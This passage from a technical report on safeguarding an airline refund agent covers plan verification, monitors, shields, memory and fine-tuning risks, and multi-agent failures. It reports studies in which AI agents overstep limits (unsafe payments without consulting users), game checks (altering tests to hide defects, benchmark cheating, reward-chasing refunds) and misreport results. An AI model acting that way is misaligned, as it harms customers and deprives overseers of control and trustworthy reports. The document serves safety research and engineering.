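4. Check whether the customer has already flown any part of the trip.
5. If not, calculate the refund and pay it, or hand the case to staff if it exceeds 500 euros.
6. Write to the customer with the decision and the reason.

The plan includes the identity check and the payment limit, ends with the customer paid and informed, and needs far fewer than the 30 tool calls the agent may make, but steps 3 and 4 are in the wrong order. If the customer has flown the outbound leg and is not entitled to a refund, the agent finds this out only after giving up the customer's seat home. A few test cases could easily miss the flaw because the plan works for everyone who hasn't flown. To repair it, the agent should swap the two steps and cancel only if the customer hasn't flown any leg.

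The booking system may not stop an agent from making a cancellation that breaks the airline's rules. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) points out that in τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, the airline's policy document warns twice that the booking tool doesn't check whether the cancellation rules are met.

### Five ways to check

| Check | Procedure | What it can establish | Main cost | How it fails |
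|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal validator | Software compares the plan with written rules | That the plan obeys those rules | Writing and updating the rules | The rules are wrong or incomplete |
| Dry run | The agent executes the plan on a copy of the system | What happens in the cases tried | Keeping the copy realistic | The flaw appears only in other cases, or the copy differs from the real system |
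| Second model as critic | Another model reads the plan and the policy, then approves or objects | Nothing for certain, but it can notice problems that no written rule covers | Extra model calls | It misses flaws or rejects sound plans |
| Planner's own review | The model that wrote the plan checks it | Nothing for certain | Extra model calls | It repeats its original mistake |
| Human approval | Staff read the plan before the agent acts | Nothing for certain, but staff can compare it with what the airline wants | Staff time | Staff are inattentive or can't follow a long plan |

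A dry run of the refund plan would use a copy of the bookings database and a payment tool that sends no money. The run would show no fault with an unused ticket, but with a half-used one it would end with a cancelled return flight and no refund. Testers therefore have to choose cases that cover each branch of the plan. Nowaczyk's vehicle agent likewise has to run a simulation before it may reduce a vehicle's power.

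Human approval takes a lot of staff time when there are many requests. If staff spent two minutes on each of 40,000 requests a month, they would need about 1,330 hours. The airline could instead have them approve a standard plan for each kind of request and review only the plans that differ from it.

### What a formal validator can prove

Researchers usually write planning problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. One file defines the possible actions, with their preconditions and effects. Another lists the objects, the starting state and the goal. A program called VAL checks a plan against both files. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2025) describes how VAL first tests whether each action's preconditions hold when the plan reaches that action. If the whole plan can run, VAL checks whether the final state matches the goal. It would reject a delivery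 plan that unloaded a package in London before the truck had driven there.

VAL follows a plan from one known starting state. But the refund agent doesn't know at the start whether the customer has flown, so its validator has to consider every answer the tools might return. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that does this. The agent writes its plan as a set of states connected by tool calls, with a condition on each branch. An automated verifier then tries to prove that every tool call meets the tool's requirements, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every possible path obeys the policy.

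For the tool calls, the verifier has to prove that

*Σ*(*s*) ∧ *g* ⇒ *P*

Here *Σ*(*s*) is everything the plan has established by the time it reaches state *s*, *g* is the condition for taking the branch, and *P* is the tool's precondition. To show that the plan can't get stuck, the verifier checks that the branches cover every case. If one branch handled bookings made less than 24 hours ago and the other handled bookings made more than 24 hours ago, a booking made exactly 24 hours ago would match neither branch.

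The policy rules concern the order of calls and the flow of data between them. One rule allows a cancellation only after a check has found that no flights on that booking have been flown. The verifier rejects an example plan in the paper that omits this check, before the agent calls any tool. The same rule would catch the refund plan above, which has the check in the wrong place. Another rule requires the refund amount to come from data in the booking, so the agent can't make one up.

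He and colleagues had a language model draft these rules from the policy and the tool descriptions, then checked each clause of the draft by hand and added what was missing. The airline could reuse the rules for every request until the policy changed.

Some policies are hard to express as fixed rules. *PROBE* (2026) used 20 policies for a simulated flight-booking service. Software could check 16 of them directly, but the researchers initially used a language model to help judge the other four, including one that required the customer to explicitly confirm a change. Formal tools also have technical limits. *Scaling LLM Planning* (2025) could not use VAL because VAL didn't support the PDDL features that the paper's problems needed.

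### Model-written plans with and without a verifier

Early language models planned badly. They could not reliably solve the Blocksworld puzzles in PlanBench, a 2023 benchmark, even though these required rearranging at most five blocks and never needed more than 16 steps. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), Kambhampati and colleagues responded with a design called LLM-Modulo, in which the model only proposes plans and external critics, including formal verifiers, decide whether to accept them. In the travel-planning version in *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework* (2024), the critics returned their objections to the model until they all accepted a plan or 10 rounds had passed.

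The claim in Kambhampati and colleagues' title, that LLMs can't plan, no longer holds. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) created 360 new tasks in eight domains, some with hundreds of blocks, and checked every plan with the plan validator VAL. In the latest version of the study, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks, compared with 234 for the best conventional planning program. GPT-5 solved 205 and GPT-3.5 solved none. When the researchers replaced all the names in the tasks with random strings, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231.

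Even so, the best model produced no valid plan for 115 of the 360 tasks. The conventional planners also failed on many tasks, but they are built to return only valid plans. A language model can return invalid ones, so without VAL a user couldn't tell which to discard. The tasks were deliberately hard, and their plans were much longer than a refund plan. The conventional planners also needed far less computation, typically solving tasks within seconds on a single processor core.

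A model may produce an invalid plan without any warning. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) gradually replaced the meaningful terms in Blocksworld problems without changing the problems themselves. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% to 40.0%, but the model never declined to answer. The small drop for Gemini 3.1 Pro in a similar test suggests that the best models depend less on familiar names. An airline whose database uses obscure internal codes should still test its agent on those codes.

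Efficient plans do not show that an agent is safe. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) found in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* that Gemini 3 Pro could produce the shortest possible plans for puzzles with over 100 target blocks. As the puzzles grew, it began to fail completely on some of them without first producing longer plans. When two target blocks shared a tower, however, its valid plans became 25–35% longer than necessary. An operator who waits for plans to get visibly worse might therefore get no warning on some kinds of task.

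### Critics and self-review

A model can check a plan without anyone writing formal rules, but it may approve a bad plan. In early tests on Blocksworld, models reviewing their own plans accepted nearly all the invalid ones. Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, got much better results by telling the model to go through the plan one action at a time, check each action's preconditions and work out the next state. If the model found an error, it added the failed plan and the criticism to its prompt and tried again.

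With this method, Gemini 1.5 Pro's success rate on puzzles with three to five blocks rose from 49.8% to 89.3%. Taking a majority vote over five reviews gave results almost as good as feedback from VAL. On a harder set of delivery problems, success rose only from 18.9% to 32.8%. A smaller model, Gemma-2 27B, did not improve on Blocksworld at all. These models date from 2024, so current ones would probably score higher.

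The model was in effect doing VAL's check itself, with a complete and correct set of rules in its prompt. Self-review is less promising when nobody has written such rules. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work, and that none met the standard it expects of its employees. In an earlier round, models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than on open-ended ones that called for judgement (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Epoch was not testing plan review, but reviewing a plan without written rules also calls for judgement.

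The earlier round also included a mistake that self-review should have caught. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and set their token budget too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A review that only compared its conclusions with its data would have missed the mistake because it was in the set-up.

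A second model may catch a mistake that the planner missed, though it may also miss the same mistakes. *PolicyGuard* (2026) uses a second model as a critic to check each action that would change a customer's data. If the critic rejects an action, the system removes it from the agent's history and tells the agent how to fix it. An airline using this design should log blocked actions separately, or staff reading the history won't see how often the agent tried to break a rule. The researchers tested the system on 50 airline tasks. The correct response was to refuse in 24 and to act in 26, so a critic that blocked every action would fail about half of them.

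A critic can reject more sound plans than flawed ones. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of every 1,000 refund plans are flawed, and the critic rejects 90% of the flawed plans and 5% of the sound ones. It rejects 18 flawed plans and 49 sound ones, so nearly three-quarters of its rejections are mistaken. If the planner rewrites a sound plan in response, it may introduce an error. The 2025 paper by Bohnet and colleagues cites earlier research in which models that tried to correct themselves sometimes changed right answers to wrong ones.

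Retrying until the critic approves also gives a flawed plan more chances to get through. Suppose a customer has no right to cancel, so every plan that ends in a cancellation is flawed. If the critic misses 10% of flawed plans independently and the planner submits 10 of them, the chance that it approves at least one is

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

If the agent has to hand the case to staff after two rejections, the chance of accepting a bad plan falls to 19%. A formal verifier with the right rule would reject all 10 plans, so LLM-Modulo's retry loop is much safer with a formal verifier than with another language model.

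### Checking while the agent acts

A sound plan can be out of date by the time the agent acts on it. For example, a customer might board the outbound flight after the agent has checked the booking for flown legs. The last check before an irreversible step should therefore use current data. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* describes a gate that compares each proposed change with the rules and the current database. If the gate refuses a change, the agent receives an ordinary error message.

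The agent's scaffold should also check the result of each action. In Soteria, a monitor compares every tool's output with the output specified in the tool's description. If the payment tool's description includes a confirmation number and the tool doesn't return one, the system stops. The verifier relied on that description when it approved the plan, so its approval is no longer trustworthy.

Before each call, the same monitor blocks any action that would break a rule. The agent can then look for a permitted alternative in the remaining steps of its plan. He and colleagues tested the system with four models on 207 tasks. It followed the rules in every run, while other methods did so in at most 93% of runs. That result follows largely from the design, because the monitor blocks violations of the same rules the researchers used for scoring. The system's task completion rate was also 4.7 to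 43.9 percentage points higher than that of the best alternative, depending on the model and benchmark. This result is more informative, because an agent could block every bad action and still complete few tasks. It is good evidence that a verified plan helps agents finish their work.

An agent also needs to know when to abandon its plan. If it replans after every surprise, it may never finish, but if it never replans, it will follow a plan that no longer fits. Nowaczyk borrows a rule from older agent designs that an agent should keep to its plan while the plan's conditions hold and reconsider only on set triggers, such as a failed precondition or new evidence. For the refund agent, a rejected card would be a trigger, but a slow database would not. The new plan needs the same checks as the first and must start from the current situation, in which the booking may already be cancelled.

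Checkpoints make this easier. At a checkpoint, the scaffold verifies the state of the task and saves it before the agent continues. Xing and Lin suggest placing checkpoints where an unreliable output could affect a high-stakes or irreversible decision, and sending uncertain cases to a person or a fallback. They offer this as a research direction and have not tested it. The refund agent would need one checkpoint before it cancels a booking and another before it pays.

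Returning to a checkpoint restores the agent's records but doesn't bring back a seat that someone else has bought. The agent then needs a compensating action, such as offering the customer a seat on another flight, to make up for the effect it can't undo. The airline should choose a compensating action for each irreversible step in advance and decide who has the authority to take it. The agent can't make a leaked address private again, so disclosures need the strictest checks beforehand.

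Stopping rules prevent endless tool calls and rounds of self-criticism, but a badly timed stop can do harm. If the refund agent reaches its limit of 30 tool calls after cancelling the booking but before paying the refund, the customer has neither a flight nor the money. If the cancellation and the steps after it can take up to six calls, including retries, the agent should not cancel a booking once it has used more than 24 calls. If it still has to stop after cancelling, it should tell staff exactly which steps it has completed.

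### How a valid plan can still fail

A validator's verdict depends on its description of the domain. Suppose the airline's policy allows a refund at any time if the airline cancelled the flight, but the formal rules omit this exception. The validator will reject every plan that pays these customers and approve plans that refuse them. The airline can look for such errors by applying the formal rules to old cases that staff decided and investigating each disagreement. It should also be wary of using the same model to draft the rules and write the plans, since the model may misread a clause the same way both times.

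The stated goal can be wrong too. Suppose someone turns the manager's instruction to close tickets quickly into the formal goal "ticket status is closed". VAL would accept a plan whose only step is changing the status field, because the plan meets its preconditions and reaches the goal. A planner that looked for the shortest plan would choose it over one that paid the customer. A second validator would not help, because it would use the same goal. A member of staff who read the plan would see that nobody gets any money. Human approval is therefore most valuable for the goal and the standard plans, while software can check the order of the steps in each case.

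## Letting an agent adapt without losing its safeguards

The airline's refund agent may change after testing. It may store notes about past cases, write itself a new tool or receive further training, and any of these can weaken a safeguard that worked in the tests. Adaptation is safe if the agent still stays within its stated limits afterwards.

### Four kinds of change

The table separates changes by where they are stored, because this determines how long they last and how the airline can undo them. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training.

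| Change | What can go wrong | How soon it shows | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacting within a run | The agent drops a check or drifts from its goal | During the run | Start a new run and correct actions already taken |
| Storing memories between runs | A one-off permission or a lucky result becomes a general rule | Sometimes after one stored case, but perhaps only on a different kind of task | Delete the memory and everything derived from it |
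| Acquiring tools or workflows | A new tool has a flaw, or a new step favours harmful outputs | Perhaps not until an unusual input exposes the flaw | Remove the tool or restore the old workflow, then check past uses |
| Updating weights | The model stops refusing harmful requests | After as few as 100 training examples, if someone tests for it | Reload the old weights |

Changes within a run are the easiest to undo, but they can happen quickly. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, tested models on hard maths problems after up to five rounds of easy ones, which the models could solve without a coding tool. The earlier rounds stayed in the prompt, and the weights did not change. The researchers had trained one small model to use the tool. It did so on 57.3% of the hard problems at the start but on 17.2% after five rounds, and its accuracy fell from 59.2% to 45.2%.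 The refund agent might similarly stop checking for flown legs after hundreds of tickets that had none.

An agent can also lose a safeguard when its context is compacted into a summary. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) cites real incidents in which agents took destructive actions after a summary left out the user's constraints.

### How the refund agent learns to overpay

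Suppose the refund agent stores each request, its decision and the customer's satisfaction score from 1 to 5, and reads similar cases before it decides a new one. As an illustration, the airline owes money on 70% of requests. Customers who receive money give an average score of 4.8, and those whom the agent rightly refuses give 2.0. An agent that follows the policy then averages

0.7 × 4.8 + 0.3 × 2.0 = 3.96

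If the agent pays everyone, its average satisfaction score rises to 4.8, but it makes 12,000 wrong payments a month, 300 times the airline's limit. The scores don't reflect these errors because customers seldom complain about money they weren't owed.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated customer-service agent that became unsafe as it learned from experience. The agent stored its experiences over 100 rounds, and the researchers tested it with 10 queries every 10 rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when its safety collapsed. The logs showed that between rounds 50 and 60 it had refunded an unreasonable request and received a high rating, after which it treated refunds as a way to get high ratings. The test was small and used an older model, Qwen2.5-72B, so it can't be used to predict when another agent would change, but it shows that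 one highly rated mistake can be enough to make an agent unsafe.

The researchers also wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a stored history that favoured a harmful shortcut. Seven models given this history acted against the interests of the user or the business in 71.8% of cases on average, and none did so without it. Telling the models to treat memories as references, not rules, reduced the rate to 51.4%.

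The airline would do better to change the feedback. It could use satisfaction scores only to improve the wording of letters, and judge payment decisions only against the policy. The agent's memory would then record whether each payment was correct, but not how the customer felt about it.

### Memories of harmless work

Memory can weaken safeguards even when the feedback is sound. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) had six models do minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When an agent asked for confirmation, the user told it not to keep asking, and the agent could write a note for later sessions. In a new session, the researchers gave the same model a simulated high-stakes task containing a problem it could find by looking.

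Without memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 acted without consulting the user in under 1% of these runs. With their notes, Sonnet did so in about 80% of runs and Opus in about 54%. In one task, Sonnet's note led it to send a $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account in all 10 attempts, but without the note it raised the problem every time. Claude Fable 5, the strongest model in the study, acted without asking in only about 5% of runs.

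An AI model judged 93% of the notes to be broader than the user's instruction. Agents still took unsafe actions in 79% of runs with notes that read as narrow, compared with 86% with the broadest notes, so an airline can't make a memory safe just by having staff read it. Unsafe actions also increased when agents received the original conversation instead of a note, though usually by less.

In another experiment, agents spent ten sessions updating software tests that were out of date. They were then given correct tests that had caught a broken safeguard, such as a permission check that gave unknown users an administrator's rights. Claude Sonnet 5 altered the test to hide the defect in 82% of runs when it had its notes from the earlier sessions, and in 3% when it didn't. On a separate benchmark that agents could pass only by cheating, notes from the same kind of work raised Opus 4.8's cheating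 rate from 29% to 74%. They raised Sonnet 4.6's rate by only 4 percentage points and Fable 5's by 1, so greater capability didn't consistently protect against the problem.

The researchers designed these scenarios to provoke failures and loaded the relevant memory automatically, so the failure rates do not show how often deployed agents fail in this way. The researchers suggest storing each memory with the task and person it applies to, and having the agent ask the user before it relies on a remembered preference to take an irreversible action. They have not tested either remedy.

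*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports smaller effects from more ordinary memories. Seven models gathered experience only from harmless web or household tasks and then faced harmful requests. On one set of browser tasks, the share of harmful requests carried out rose from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o. To check that longer prompts weren't the cause, the researchers ran a related experiment that replaced the memories with extra instructions of equal length, and the rates stayed at 17% and 38%.

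In tests where the agents kept learning, the increase appeared early and didn't go away. The memories described how to complete tasks and contained little about when to stop. Adding memories of refusals made the agents safer, but they also began to refuse harmless requests. The refund agent has the same problem, since it may learn to pay if its memory is full of paid claims, or to withhold money the airline owes if most of what it remembers is refusals.

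### New tools and workflows

A tool can work well on the task an agent wrote it for and fail on the next. Shao and colleagues tested this with 25 pairs of tasks. In one pair, the agent first had to unpack an ordinary archive file and might write a tool to do it. It then had to unpack an archive that could contain a file path leading outside the intended folder. Averaged over eight models, agents acted unsafely on the second task in 65.5% of cases, either because the tool was flawed or because they used a sound tool carelessly. Similarly, the refund agent might write a tool that finds bookings by surname, then refund the wrong passenger on a flight with two people named García.

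Tools that an agent gets from outside are even riskier. When the researchers hid malicious code in popular software projects, the best of six models refused to turn the project into a tool in only 7.3% of cases. Prompting for a safety assessment of the project before converting it raised this rate to 69.0%, but nearly a third of the malicious projects still got through.

A new workflow can be harmful even if each step looks harmless. Shao and colleagues used an automatic method to improve an agent's workflow for writing code. The winning workflow generated three answers and chose the best. The agent's refusal rate for harmful coding requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, partly because the selection step favored detailed answers, and the most detailed answer was sometimes the most harmful. Adding a safety reminder to that step raised the rate only to 13.1%.

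### Safety lost in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a model to a particular job. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 100 harmless examples raised the share of harmful requests it complied with from 6.2% to 75.4%. Its score on a test of general knowledge fell much less, from 68.6% to 55.0%, so an operator who checked only its usefulness could miss most of the damage.

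The fine-tuned model could still recognise harmful requests. Copying the original model's final-layer activity into it restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusal over compliance. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning had disrupted the link between recognising a harmful request and refusing it. This may explain why training on just 10 safety examples was enough to reduce compliance with harmful requests to zero.

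LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights, prevented the loss at first. Compliance was 2.4% after 100 harmless examples but reached 44.8% after 5,000. Guo and colleagues tested only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models, so the size of these effects may differ in larger models.

Fine-tuning for agentic work has similar results. Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on harmless web tasks. Afterwards it completed 22.4% of ordinary test tasks, up from 2.4%, but it also completed 61.9% of harmful tasks, up from 23.8%. Some of this increase in harmful tasks may reflect greater skill rather than less caution. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, completed four times as many harmful tasks after training, even though it also refused more of them. The harm to an operator is the same whatever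 the cause, but the remedy may differ, because restoring refusals won't help with harmful tasks the model never refused.

Fine-tuning can make a model safer or less safe. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that one family of medical models was consistently safer than the general models it came from, while three others were less safe. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), medical training lowered safety scores at both model sizes tested, and by more in the larger model. These effects are also hard to measure. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) shows that fine-tuned models may answer safety questions incoherently, that automatic judges are unreliable on such answers, and that the choice of benchmark or judge can change the conclusion.

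The length of training may also matter. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) studied training models on insecure code, which can make them behave badly on unrelated questions. The models learned the coding task before they began behaving badly, so stopping training early could avoid most of the harm. For GPT-4o, a much lower learning rate removed 76.5% of the bad behaviour and kept 97.7% of performance on the task.

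A model that trains itself can gradually become less safe. Shao and colleagues tracked models that set and solved their own coding problems, and found that safety declined over 200 training steps. A short round of safety training afterwards raised one model's rate of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. Guo and colleagues did achieve a full recovery, but since recovery is not guaranteed, an airline should keep the old weights and not count on repairing the new ones.

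### Limits that learning cannot remove

Control engineering offers three ways to let a system learn within limits. The first builds the limit into the learning itself. In a constrained decision problem, the agent looks for the strategy that solves

maximise E[*R*] subject to E[*C*] ≤ *d*

Here *R* is the total reward in a run, *C* is the total cost, *d* is the limit, and E is the average over all possible runs. For the refund agent, *R* could be the satisfaction score and *C* the amount it wrongly pays or withholds. Training methods usually handle the limit by subtracting a penalty from the reward and increasing that penalty while the average cost exceeds *d*.

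This would stop the agent from paying everyone, but if overpaying raises satisfaction, the agent still has a reason to overpay up to the limit. A limit on the average also permits rare disasters. Suppose the limit is 1 euro per request. One agent wastes 50 euros on 2% of requests. Another wastes nothing except on one request in a million, when it publishes the customer database at a cost of 1 million euros. Both cost 1 euro per request on average. Over a year of 480,000 requests, the second agent has a 38% chance of publishing the database at least once.

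The airline could instead limit the average cost of the worst cases. Over the worst 1 in 10,000 requests, the first agent costs 50 euros per request and the second costs 10,000. But estimating this requires data on very rare events. The method also assumes that the airline can measure each cost when it arises and that future requests resemble those in training. An agent that meets the limit at the end of training may have exceeded it earlier, which matters if it learns on real customers. An airline that rents a model and only writes prompts can't train it this way.

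A shield sits outside the agent and blocks unsafe actions. Engineers first work out the set *S* of states from which the system can always avoid failure, whatever happens next. The shield then allows action *a* in state *s* only if

every state that could follow from *s* and *a* is in *S*

This differs from a list of forbidden actions because it accounts for what an action could lead to. The earlier rule that the refund agent must not cancel a booking after 24 tool calls works like a small shield. Cancelling is not forbidden in itself, but that late it could leave the agent with too few calls to pay the customer.

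The shield is separate from the agent, so nothing the agent learns can weaken it, provided the agent can't edit it. However, engineers need a correct model of every state and every possible effect of an action. They can write one for payments, where the state might consist of the identity check, the amount due and any earlier refund, but not for letters, because they can't list every sentence that would reveal personal data. A new tool has effects that the model doesn't include, so the shield should block it until someone has added those effects to the model.

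The Simplex architecture pairs a complex controller, which normally runs the system, with a simple backup that engineers have verified. A monitor switches to the backup before the system reaches a state from which it could no longer recover. For example, an experimental controller might fly an aircraft until the plane nears the limits within which the backup can keep it stable.

The refund agent's simple controller could be a short program that stops new payments, records any unfinished refund and sends the case to staff. This would work if the agent stopped halfway through a payment, but the controller couldn't undo a disclosure. The monitor must therefore check letters before the agent sends them, even though it has no exact boundary between acceptable and unacceptable letters. The fallback also needs enough staff. At five minutes per case, 40,000 requests a month would take them more than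 3,300 hours.

Xing and Lin list rollback and switching to simpler, more conservative policies among the open research problems for agents. For the refund agent, it makes sense to use a shield for payments and database changes, where the rules are exact, and to rely on testing and review for the text the agent writes.

### A procedure for changes

The airline also needs a way to decide which changes to accept. A workable procedure has six steps:

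1. Name what must not change. For the refund agent, this includes the identity check, the 500-euro limit, its permissions and the tests themselves.
2. Record the change, its source, and the versions of the model, prompt, memory and tools before and after it.
3. Rerun the safety tests with the new memory or tools in place.
4. Release the new version to a small share of cases.
5. Compare its results with those of the old version on similar cases.
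6. Restore the old version if the results cross a limit set in advance.

Not every stored fact needs all six steps. The agent can remember that a customer prefers Spanish, as long as it uses the note only for that customer. Anything that affects how it treats other customers should wait for the next tested release. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey based on 683 papers, similarly treats an update's success as evidence that it is useful, but not as permission to apply it more widely.

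The safety tests should include tasks unlike those the agent learned from, because the notes in Liang and colleagues' study caused harm only on later tasks of a different kind. They should also include tasks the agent already did well, because *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) found that agents lost skills they had mastered, whether they changed their workflows, tools, weights or memory.

Comparing each version of an agent only with the one before it can hide a slow decline. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of an agent that becomes 1% less compliant with safety rules in each generation. No single drop would raise an alarm, but after 50 generations compliance would be about 60% of its original level (0.99^50). This figure is calculated, not measured, but it is a good reason to also compare every version with the first approved one.

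A small release is better at revealing a high failure rate than at confirming a low one. If the new version gets 2% of requests, it will handle 800 a month. An agent that had learned to pay everyone would make about 240 wrong payments in that time, and an audit would quickly reveal the problem. But an agent that made errors at exactly the limit of 1 in 1,000 would make 0.8 wrong payments a month on average, so a month without errors would barely distinguish it from an agent with twice that error rate.

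Rolling back a change is harder when other parts of the agent have already used it. Suppose the agent stores one unjustified refund as a success, turns it into a general rule and builds the rule into a workflow. Deleting the original memory leaves the rule and the workflow in place, so the record should link each item to whatever the agent derived from it. Chen and colleagues found little research on repairing derived items, or on whether a problem returns once the agent starts learning again. After a rollback, the airline should correct any payments the faulty version made, and repeat the failed test when learning resumes.

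### How regulators treat planned changes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows makers of medical devices that use AI to submit a predetermined change control plan when they apply to market a device. The plan describes the planned changes, explains how the maker will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application, but a change outside the plan may need one.

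The EU's AI Act applies a related rule to high-risk systems. Before release, the provider must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. The provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the original assessment did not plan for and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented do not count as substantial modifications.

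Both regimes reward planning, but they differ in who checks the plan. The FDA reviews it before the device goes on sale, whereas the AI Act lets providers of many high-risk systems do the assessment themselves. Under the AI Act, a company that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. This might happen to a business that gives a purchased agent new tools.

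Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act assumes a system's risks stay fairly stable after deployment, an assumption that fits adaptive agents poorly. The exemption for planned changes helps only if the provider can describe those changes beforehand. A provider could specify that an agent will receive new fare rules each month and pass a fixed set of tests, but could hardly specify what the agent will learn from next month's customers. The refund agent would probably fall outside both regimes, but its operator could still use such a plan to decide which updates need no further approval.

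### Unfamiliar conditions and stale agents

An agent may also need to change because the world has changed. Flehmig and colleagues distinguish two cases. In a covariate shift, the inputs look different but the right answers stay the same, as when customers start sending screenshots of their tickets. In a semantic shift, the right answers change, as when a new law entitles passengers to money the airline could previously refuse.

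They propose a detector that flags inputs unlike those the system has learned from. Because an unfamiliar input may be harmless, a second layer shows a person how the agent is handling it. The person decides whether the agent is adapting or failing, and can switch to a fallback. They have not tested this design on an agent, and they warn that flagging every covariate shift (a change in the distribution of inputs) would produce many false alarms. If a detector wrongly flagged 5% of requests, the airline's staff would have to review 2,000 unnecessary alerts a month.

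A detector that reads only the requests can also miss a semantic shift. A customer may write the same email the day after the law changes as the day before, but the correct answer is now different. The airline therefore has to monitor its rules as well as its inputs, for example by having the agent stop and ask whenever the policy's version number differs from the one the agent was tested on.

Freezing the agent would prevent it from learning bad habits, but it would also prevent it from adapting when rules change. Suppose a fare change affects 2% of requests, or about 27 a day, and the agent decides all of them under the old rule. It would use up its monthly allowance of 40 wrong payments in a day and a half, so waiting for a monthly release would be far too slow.

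The airline can avoid much of this trade-off by keeping facts separate from behaviour. Staff can update fares and policies in a database as soon as they change, while the agent's prompt, tools, memory and weights stay fixed between tested releases. When a new rule requires different behaviour, such as asking for a document the agent has never requested, staff can handle the affected cases until the next release.

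Even then, the airline may not be able to freeze the agent for as long as it wants. If it rents the model, the provider may withdraw that version and force a change of weights. The airline should start testing a replacement before the withdrawal date, while it can still run both versions on the same cases.

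## Teams of agents working on one task

After the storm, the airline could divide the 2,000 claims among several agents. A team may finish sooner, and its members can check each other's work. But an agent can fail because another agent misinformed it, or the team can miss a step because each agent assumed another had done it.

The airline controls every agent in this team. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) call this arrangement singular governance in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*. The airline can rewrite any agent's instructions, change its permissions or stop it, which it couldn't do to another company's agents.

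### Three arrangements

The simplest team is a set of independent copies. Ten copies of the refund agent could each take 200 claims and never communicate. If one copy misreads a customer's letter, the mistake affects only that claim, but no other agent can correct it. The copies also share a model and a prompt, so if one misunderstands a fare rule, the others probably will too.

In a second arrangement, a central agent called an orchestrator divides the work, passes each part to a subagent and combines the results. The orchestrator can catch a subagent's mistake by comparing the answer with the evidence, but the orchestrator's own mistakes spread further. If it gives the wrong date for the end of the storm, every subagent will apply that date to its claims.

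Agents can also work as peers that post findings on a shared forum and comment on each other's posts. Suppose one agent posts that a voucher counts as a refund, and three others adopt the rule. A fifth agent may take the agreement of these four as confirmation, although it all comes from one post.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives examples from agents that estimated probabilities together. In one case, agents criticised each other's estimates until a correct minority view disappeared. In another, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones settled on a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence.

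### A taxonomy of team failures

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents over 1,600 records of runs from seven multi-agent frameworks. It sorts 14 kinds of failure into three groups. The refund examples in the table are invented.

| Group | Some of the failures | Example in a refund team |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Repeating finished steps, not recognising when to stop | The team keeps looking up a booking it has already found |
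| Misalignment between agents | Ignoring another agent's input, not asking for clarification | One agent reports that the customer has already flown, and another pays anyway |
| Task verification | Stopping too early, checking incompletely or wrongly | A checker confirms that a payment went out but not that the amount was right |

Human experts who labelled the same runs agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). An AI model labelled most of the collection, and its agreement with people was lower, at 0.77.

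The frameworks ran on older models such as GPT-4o, so the 14 types of failure probably occur in different proportions today. The three groups may stay relevant for longer, because many of the failures came from the design of the agent team. Cemri and colleagues improved one framework's results by changing its roles and checks while keeping the same model, although many failures remained.

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) presents a newer taxonomy that covers discussions lasting several rounds. A single run can receive several labels, since a failure often has more than one cause. The taxonomy is partly meant to help operators detect failures early, but it is based only on runs that ended in a wrong answer. Before using it as an alarm, operators would need to find out how often the same warning signs appear in successful runs.

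Some teams of agents fail because of formatting errors rather than faulty reasoning. *MASLab* (2025) examines an extreme case in which a small, older model had to recruit a team of agents by listing them in a fixed format. On a set of maths problems, 57% of the failures were format errors, which stopped the team before it could answer.

### When extra agents help

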